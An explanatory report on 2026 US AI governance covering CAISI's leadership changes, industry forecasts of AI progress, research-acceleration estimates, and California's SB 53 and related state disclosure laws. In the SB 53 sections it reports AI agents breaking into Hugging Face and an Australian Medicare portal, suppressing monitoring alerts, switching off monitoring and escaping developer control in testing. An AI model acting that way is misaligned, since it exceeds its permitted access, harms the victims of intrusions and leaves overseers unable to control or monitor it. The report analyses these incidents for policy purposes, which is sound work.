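CAISI lost two directors in 2026. Collin Burns lasted less than a week in April. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Burns was asked to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. A former employee of a developer may have a conflict of interest when testing that company's models and its rivals'. But Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time, so officials may have objected to Anthropic more than to industry ties in general.

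His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July, after three months, and NDTV reported that the administration gave no reason. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would take over as acting head. That month the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of cybersecurity flaws across government, without naming CAISI as a participant.

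In September Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Apart from the new vocabulary, NIST's page for the center describes its tasks in almost the same words as in June 2025.

In early October Trump created a separate Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the force reports directly to the president and his chief of staff and is meant to coordinate the government's efforts to keep America ahead. Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", but he has also commissioned a report on its risks from his science advisers.

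By November the centre still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Members of Congress had begun asking in August why its reports on AI systems had stopped. The latest assessment on the centre's website that month was of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June.

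If officials only wanted to protect American companies, they had no obvious reason to stop publishing about Chinese ones. An unflattering assessment of Kimi K3, the widely noticed model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July, would have suited that purpose. A small staff without a leader would explain the halt in publishing about both countries' models at least as well. The halt is also consistent with the White House wanting to control what the centre publishes about any model. NIST continued to publish guidance on AI, which suggests that there was no agency-wide ban.

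Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees could soften findings to please the industry. Others think the connection could bring the centre more attention and money, which it needs, since its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more support. The extra money would do little for the public if the White House kept the centre's findings private.

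## Forecasts made by people with a stake in the answer

Tests show what AI models can do now, but governments also have to plan for what models will do in five or ten years. Many of the forecasts they hear come from people who run AI companies and stand to gain or lose from what the public believes about the future of AI.

### Motives and inside knowledge

A forecast of fast progress can attract investors, recruits and political attention, so a company would want people to hear one at a product launch whether or not it was true. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters to expect "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*.

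A forecast of slow progress is more useful to a developer dealing with legislators, who have less reason to regulate a danger that is decades away. A forecast of severe danger can give a developer a reputation for care and lead to rules that a large company can afford to follow more easily than a small rival. David Sacks made roughly this accusation when he said Anthropic was "fear-mongering" to win regulation.

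A critic can find a commercial motive for almost any forecast a developer makes, so the motive alone is poor evidence that the forecast is wrong.

Developers' staff may also simply know more. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Its researchers could see how those models performed while outsiders were still extrapolating from older ones. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI.)

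### Different questions, different dates

The forecasts in the table range from "imminently" to 2050. The last two come from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that conducts surveys and tournaments. Superforecasters are people who made unusually accurate predictions in earlier tournaments.

| Who and when | What would have to happen | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, January 2025 | AI is "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | 2026 or 2027 |
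| Amodei, May 2025 | Overall unemployment reaches 10–20% | Possibly within one to five years |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | OpenAI builds an automated AI researcher | March 2028 (a target) |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | AI at least doubles the pace of AI progress | "May imminently" happen |
| Panel experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists | 2050 (median, if it happens before 2100) |
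| Panel superforecasters, April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 (median, on the same condition) |

OpenAI's date is a goal, and the company has not said how likely it is to meet it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI believes it has already built an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. The automated researcher is the next step. OpenAI's economists might have estimated the probability of such events, but the company reportedly sidelined their long-run forecasting.

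The panel's question is much more demanding. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour. A system that automated AI research in 2028 would fail this test if it were still worse than good lawyers or nurse managers, or if its developer kept it for internal use. The panel could therefore be right about 2050 even if OpenAI hits its target.

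Even the institute's own summary defines AGI inconsistently. A footnote describes it as a system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, a different standard from the 90th percentile.

The condition "before 2100" also matters. The median estimates were an 80% chance that AGI would arrive by then and, if it did, a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2050, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%. The experts put the conditional chance at 75% by 2065, which places 62.5% at around 2057. This is only approximate, because it combines medians from separate questions, but a headline saying that experts expect AGI by 2050 would give a date about seven years too early.

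The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts something even narrower, the arrival of an "automated coder". It defines this as an AI so useful that the leading developer would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In mid-2026 the project said its forecasts had moved slightly earlier.

Definitions don't explain every gap. Amodei's "almost all humans at almost all things" is fairly close to the panel's definition of AGI, yet the experts' answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Amodei and the panel similarly disagree about jobs. In 2025 the median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if the earlier trend continued. That is hard to reconcile with unemployment of 10–20%, although Amodei said only that AI "could" cause it.

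### Do insiders expect faster progress?

If commercial interest biases forecasts towards fast progress, industry staff should forecast faster progress than academics. The Forecasting Research Institute compared computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and industry staff in the panel's first three surveys, in 2025. It made 408 comparisons between pairs of groups and found a statistically significant difference in 32 of them, or 7.8%. Chance alone would produce about 5%. The institute concluded that the groups largely predicted similar futures.

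This is good evidence against the idea that everyone in the industry exaggerates, but it is a weak test of whether developers' staff do. Of the 76 industry members, only 20 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. If those 20 expected an event five years earlier than everyone else, the industry group's average would move by only about 16 months. The survey could easily miss a shift of that size.

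The leaders of AI companies did forecast much faster progress than the panel. Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all suggested that AI would match or surpass people within a few years. They had more to gain from saying so in public than an employee has from answering a survey. But people who expected powerful AI soon also had more reason to start an AI company, so the leaders may have held these views before they had a financial stake in them.

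The institute also made a mistake when it compared the panel with these leaders. It described a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and asked the experts what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of events. Their average answer was 23%, which the institute presented as the probability of the scenario itself.

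The share of a panel that an expert expects to choose "rapid" can be very different from the chance the expert gives to most of the panel choosing it. Suppose an expert is certain that progress will be ambiguous, and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid while the rest choose something slower. That expert answers 23% but sees no chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid". The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after critics pointed out the problem. The error didn't require a commercial motive, but it would still have misled a reader who compared the 23% with Amodei's statements.

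### When forecasts came due

Comparing forecasts with what happened is a better test than comparing them with each other. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) scored predictions about three AI tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). Experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, respectively, to the results that AI systems achieved by June 2025. None of these errors was extreme, but the experts underestimated progress on all three tests, and the superforecasters underestimated it even more.

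The panel made a similar error in 2026. It forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate, which is stricter than the usual 50%. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos at 3.1 hours, so most of the increase forecast for the next eight months had already happened.

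The Forecasting Research Institute judged in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. Anyone who dismissed fast forecasts because they came from AI companies would therefore have done worse on these questions than someone who took them seriously. Some people with no obvious commercial stake also expect rapid progress. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years before the median expert did.

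But the argument about AGI or jobs depends on whether companies can use AI reliably in messier work, so progress on benchmarks doesn't settle it. Forecasts of fast progress have failed too. In December 2024 Musk said it was "increasingly likely" that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. Nine months after that deadline, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers who did its pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with all of its central ideas, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

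Surveys of AI researchers have also moved towards earlier dates for AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares a median forecast of 2061, published in 2018, with a median of 2047 from a 2023 survey. The shift may reflect real progress, but 2047 was 24 years away when the researchers answered, and forecasters have long placed AGI 15 to 25 years in the future. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey, cautions that its respondents are experts in AI research and may lack skill in forecasting.

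### How much research does Claude lead?

Forecasters who want to know whether AI will speed up its own development need data that only developers have. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The ratings may be wrong about who led a piece of work, and if newer models rate work differently from older ones, the index can rise without any change in the work. The share of research that Claude leads also differs from its share of the progress. For example, Claude could lead a thousand small bug fixes while people devise one new training method that produces most of the improvement.

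Anthropic also reported that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Both findings suited the company, because a high and rising index impresses investors, while a doubling of pace would have brought Anthropic close to a threshold in its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Both findings could still be true, because AI can take over many tasks before it makes the whole company much faster.

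Two months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reached a more dramatic conclusion. METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

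The main published evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. On this measure, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval is well above 1, so the index is much stronger evidence that progress has accelerated than that its pace has doubled.

The estimate also depends on the analysis. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR treats the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR warned that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace was 30% higher than in that period, a ratio of 1.9 would fall to about 1.5 (1.9 / 1.3).

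The baseline also matters for Anthropic's threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that the acceleration must plausibly come from AI. Progress twice as fast as in a slow period might not meet that test. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has probably crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in its stock-market prospectus that it "may imminently" do so.

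METR's result counts against the suspicion that Anthropic was exaggerating. The company's system cards had given estimates of at least 1.5 times for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5, both lower than METR's figure, which included newer unreleased models. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt, an outside AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But METR's estimate relies on data from Anthropic, so it is only partly independent.

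Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that this evidence was commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic did let METR publish its alarming overall conclusion, but readers have to trust METR about much of the evidence behind it, including most of the reasons for believing that AI caused the acceleration.

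### From a doubling to a forecast

Cotra uses METR's finding to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently the developer's methods use that power. Suppose growth in computing and better methods each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If total progress doubles to four and computing still contributes one, better methods must now contribute three, which means they are improving three times as fast.

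Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power matter equally, so the rate at which methods improve is proportional to the square root of their product. Tripling that rate with the same computing power takes 3² = 9 times as much effective labour. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough estimate is ten times as much labour.

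Anthropic's staff gave a similar answer in informal polls, estimating that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The match is less reassuring than it looks because it depends on the assumption that labour accounts for half of research progress. At 70%, the same tripling would need only about 4.8 times as much labour, and at 30%, about 39 times.

The polls are also weak evidence. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought employees had put little effort into their answers, and pointed out that speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In its May review of Anthropic's risk report, METR had already objected to the sample size and wording of an earlier staff survey, citing its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

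Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no evidence of major bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but said it was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its view several times during the assessment. The forecast depends on an assumption about bottlenecks that outsiders cannot check, because Anthropic redacted the analysis.

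### OpenAI's agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, estimated how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. The estimate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Such a change could affect the overall success rate because, in the company's breakdown, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models. For example, if agents always completed 80% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, and monitoring grew from 20% to 40% of delegated tasks with coding making up the rest, overall success would rise from 36% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

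OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. In separate questions, the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its staff. These answers show that researchers value the agents highly, but hypothetical choices don't measure how much faster researchers work with them.

The report includes findings that a promotional document might have left out, such as complaints from some researchers that agents produce "AI slop" that needs close checking. OpenAI also used the report to argue that governments should make developers publish indicators of how AI speeds up research, a rule that would apply to its rivals too.

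### Pachocki's figures

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published Pachocki's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which disclosed a measure of training progress that the company had previously kept private. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. If a model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on to the *N* tokens that actually come next, its log-perplexity is

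*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*, with *n* = *N*.

A lower loss (*L*) means better predictions. OpenAI gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability a model gave to the correct token (the geometric mean, *e*^−*L*) rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

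Nobody could have predicted from those percentages that the third model would solve open problems in mathematics, and Pachocki admits that the link between scores and abilities was not clear beforehand. He nevertheless expects further "transformative capabilities" at between 0.68 and 0.70, where the typical probability is about 50%. He also thinks AI could conceivably bring a rush of advances in pretraining, like the one he saw in mathematics, "as soon as 2027".

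Perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A reader of thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A forecaster who relied on perplexity alone in 2025 would have concluded that OpenAI was barely making progress.

Some of that flat stretch may also come from a change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens. Suppose a model's log-perplexity is 0.90 per token on a passage of 250 tokens, a total of 225. If a new method divides the same passage into 225 longer tokens, a model that predicts it equally well scores 225 / 225 = 1.00, which looks worse. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph was an artefact of measurement, which thezvi doubts but considers possible.

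OpenAI calculated the scores on its own internal code, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), so outsiders can't repeat the test without OpenAI's permission. Microsoft got permission and reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison is fair because both companies use the same tokens, but other developers' scores may not be comparable. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports Google DeepMind researchers' objection that a low score does not prove a model is accurate.

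Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, that they will not pass until they can monitor their models better. A common limit would hold back the leading developer and give the others time to catch up, so its commercial effect on OpenAI depends on whether OpenAI is in the lead. Anthropic had not published equivalent scores, and thezvi suggests that restrictions around its stock-market listing might prevent it from doing so before 14 December.

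In a footnote, Pachocki attributes the steep improvement in OpenAI's scores during 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to automation. METR tentatively gave AI most of the credit for progress at Anthropic. The companies may differ, or the gap may arise because METR considered pretraining while Pachocki considered benchmark scores. Either way, OpenAI gave its agents less credit than it could have, which is hard to explain as promotion.

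### Who pays the forecasters

Forecasting groups outside the AI companies have funders with interests of their own. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, has supported both Epoch AI and the Forecasting Research Institute. Its main donors include the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whom Anthropic named as an investor when it announced a funding round in 2021. A donor worried about AI might prefer forecasters who expect danger, and an investor in Anthropic could profit if people expected fast progress.

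People with these interests do not all give the same forecast. The institute's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, much later than the dates AI executives give. The panel also covers subjects that company papers largely neglect. In spring 2026, 68% of its experts and 67% of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, compared with 51% of superforecasters.

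Epoch publishes a list of its funders, but the list doesn't show which shares those donors own. METR takes no payment from developers, but it uses their free tokens for research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

Forecasters who accept no support from AI developers can still depend on them through METR's measurements. The AI Futures Project has used METR's time horizons to predict when an automated coder will arrive, and the Forecasting Research Institute asks its panel to predict future time horizons. Both groups' forecasts therefore depend partly on which models developers let METR test, and when.

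## Laws that require developers to disclose risks

METR could study the pace of research at Anthropic only because Anthropic gave it access. A law can instead compel a developer to publish information or give it to a government. The main American example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws.

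### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models exceed this figure today, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The law also covers developers based outside California if people in the state can use their models. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliated companies, had revenue of over $500 million in the previous calendar year.

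The table summarises the main duties, using the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| What the developer must provide | Who must provide it | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Yearly review, with important changes published within 30 days | Anyone |
| Basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses | All frontier developers | By the model's release | Anyone |
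| Summary of catastrophic risk assessments and their results | Large developers | By the model's release | Anyone |
| Summary of risk assessments for models used internally | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same office, or another suitable authority for the 24-hour report |

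A developer writes its own safety framework, which must explain how the developer sets danger thresholds, reduces risks, uses outside evaluators and protects its models from theft. The law doesn't set the thresholds or name any tests. Once the framework is public, the developer has to follow it. The developer can change the framework, as OpenAI did when it dropped persuasion from its own, but it must publish the new version and its reasons.

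A developer must publish the report only when it makes a model available to others. OpenAI had not released the experimental models that broke into Hugging Face, so it did not have to publish a report on them at the time. Developers send the summaries of internal risk to the state through a confidential portal, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and the public has no right to see them.

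Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must explain each redaction as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. These rules are stricter than many evaluators' contracts, because embarrassment isn't a permitted reason to redact. But nobody outside the company has to approve the redactions before publication.

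SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, whereas the EU can fine a developer up to 3% of annual revenue.

SB 53's penalties apply only to large developers, although smaller ones also have to report incidents. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few customers could miss the 15-day deadline without risking a fine under the law.

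### Which risks count as catastrophic

A catastrophic risk under SB 53 must be foreseeable and material. The model must be able to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage to property, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
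- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something else without it that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The table applies this definition to three invented cases. In the first, a chatbot helps an amateur release a pathogen that makes 200 people seriously ill. In the second, two million office workers lose their jobs to AI over three years, and their lost wages come to $80 billion a year. In the third, a companion chatbot leads millions of people to withdraw gradually from their friends, and 60 of them are seriously injured.

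| | Biological attack | Job losses | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough harm? | Yes | Doubtful, because wages may not count as property | Yes, if the 60 injuries are added together |
| Single incident? | Yes | No | No |
| One of the three kinds of conduct? | Yes | No | No |
| Must a large developer assess and report the risk? | Yes | No | No |

Only the biological risk has to appear in the developer's framework and public reports. The developer still chooses the test and the threshold, and publishes a summary. It can also leave out any risk from information that is publicly available in a similar form elsewhere. That exception would cover a chatbot that recites a textbook, but probably not one that tells an amateur why an experiment keeps failing.

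The job losses would not qualify even if wages counted as property, because replacing workers isn't one of the three kinds of conduct. The dependence case would fail for the same reason, even if all 60 injuries happened on one day. SB 53 also excludes losses in the value of shares, so a stock-market crash would not count as damage. SB 53 therefore would not require OpenAI to publish the research on jobs and career advice that it reportedly dropped.

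A narrow definition has practical advantages. A company can tell fairly easily whether a biological attack would qualify, and an emergency office is poorly suited to handle research on employment. Other laws can deal with the excluded harms. At least eight states have sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children and has coached people to kill themselves, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says it has built protections for children into the product.

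But those lawsuits began after people were allegedly harmed, and they don't require developers to check for harm regularly. SB 53 does require regular checks for risks from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which developers' frameworks already covered. The legislature said in the law that major developers had already made publishing such frameworks an "industry best practice". As in Europe, developers could influence the official risk list by writing down their own priorities first.

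### Why the Hugging Face attack didn't count

SB 53 counts a cyberattack that an AI model carries out without human supervision as a catastrophic risk, but it separately defines the incidents that developers must report. In most cases, an event is a "critical safety incident" only if it has already caused serious harm. A loss of control or the theft of a model counts if it leads to death or injury, and a cyberattack counts if the damage reaches the catastrophic level.

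The July attack therefore didn't trigger California's law, SB 53, according to a Politico report relayed in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, considers the law's omission a mistake. Airlines and hospitals study near misses because the next one may be worse, but SB 53 mostly leaves out near misses.

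One exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It applies even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. If they did this deceptively and the added risk was large enough, OpenAI had 15 days to report it to the state.

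The public can't check whether it did so, because incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law. Section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish an annual summary, with the first due on 1 January 2027. The summary will combine anonymized information, so readers may learn how many incidents the office reviewed but not which companies had them.

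The number of incidents in SB 53's annual summary could mislead readers. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI told the Attorney General that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI counted these cases itself, and not all of them were cyberattacks. If none met SB 53's definition of an incident, the summary could accurately report zero incidents at OpenAI and omit them all.

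### Two late disclosures

Two other incidents in 2026 show how long affected governments and the public can wait to be told. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and told the Australian government on 10 September.

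That was between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI found out, depending on when in August it did. If it found out before 26 August, it took longer than the 15 days SB 53 allows for reporting a critical safety incident. But the access probably wasn't such an incident unless the agent had also deceived OpenAI to avoid its controls. The 24-hour rule applies only if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI still had a duty not to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but silence about one break-in would not necessarily breach it.

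Even a timely report to California might not have reached Australia. SB 53 lets state officials share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. OpenAI and Google have also signed the EU's Code, which has separate rules on serious incidents.

After a press report, Google confirmed in September that one of its models had been involved in a breach in May. The dates alone don't show whether Google kept quiet for four months or failed to notice the breach for part of that time. The difference matters under SB 53 because the 15-day reporting period begins only when a developer discovers an incident. A company that monitors its models poorly may discover incidents months later and still report them on time.

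A developer may need to find out which system an agent entered, whether the agent copied any data and whether the weakness still exists before it can give the victim a useful warning. But the victim can't protect itself until it knows about the intrusion, and the developer can send a short warning before finishing its investigation.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the deadline for reporting a safety incident to 72 hours. The shorter deadline would not have helped much in either case if the incident fell outside the definition.

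In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It proposed requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would address the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face attack. But the passage Engadget quotes doesn't propose requiring developers to tell the victim or the public.

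OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the new proposal might partly be meant to prevent a catastrophe, but could also hinder competitors. OpenAI was already adding monitoring to its own systems, so a legal duty to monitor would mainly add costs for companies that were not already doing it.

### Independent audits

SB 53 requires companies to follow their own frameworks, and relies on company reports, employees and investigations by the Attorney General to find out whether they do. Illinois has added a yearly independent audit.

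| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, for large developers |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
| What happened to the audit proposal | A July 2025 draft required audits from 2030, but the final law did not | Legislators passed an audit requirement and negotiators later removed it | It became law |

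California's bill lost its audit requirement in its last months. In July 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that waiting until 2030 to require audits would give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Over the same period, the bill's definition of catastrophic risk became broader, as the threshold fell from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

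Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by technology companies weakened the bill. In its September analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the trade association TechNet among the groups that opposed the bill unless it was amended, but cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest changes. The analysis shows that the industry wanted changes, but not which company, if any, asked legislators to remove the audits.

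In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill by Wiener that also required audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to the technology industry's objections. Legislators may therefore have dropped the audit requirement in 2025 to avoid another veto, without anyone making a new request. Wiener predicted that the requirement could return under the next governor.

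The evidence of industry influence is more direct in New York. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says that negotiators quietly removed the audit requirement after months of talks that industry heavily influenced. The same centre describes fierce lobbying in Illinois by technology companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI. The two companies' absence from that campaign shows that developers don't always oppose audits, though both could afford audits more easily than a small competitor could.

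Illinois bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars payment that depends on the audit's result. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the auditor must report any serious departures from the framework, describe its methods and disclose conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

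These rules address several of the problems that METR and other evaluators face, because the developer can't prevent an audit or keep its existence secret. But the developer still hires the auditor, and an auditor that hopes to win next year's contract has a reason to be lenient even if this year's fee is fixed. The audit also checks whether a developer follows its own framework, so a developer that promises little or sets weak thresholds can easily pass.

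Illinois's whistleblower rules require an anonymous internal reporting process, monthly updates to the reporting employee and quarterly summaries for company directors. California's SB 53 already contains all three requirements, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says they go beyond California's law.

### Has disclosure improved?

SB 53 has made some voluntary promises enforceable. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, it could say that one would follow. A large developer that released a model covered by SB 53 in the same way today would break the law unless it had published the required information elsewhere.

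OpenAI's compliance document of May 2026 was also partly a response to California's SB 53, according to CIO Dive. But its short passage on manipulation was a response to the EU's Code, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to assess that risk.

SB 53 may change little for companies that already published system cards. It allows a system card to serve as the public report and requires only summaries of the risk assessments, so a developer could comply by adding a few facts to the document it already publishes.

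The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, published in December, measured how much companies disclosed just before SB 53 took effect. It gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses about how it builds its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it. The average score fell to 40, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

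The fall somewhat exaggerates the change, because the researchers also revised the indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. All the scores predate January 2026, so they can't show whether SB 53 has worked. A later edition could also miss the law's effects, because companies were particularly secretive about their training data and computing power, which SB 53 doesn't require them to disclose. A developer could therefore obey the law fully and still get a low score.

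### A complaint and a lawsuit

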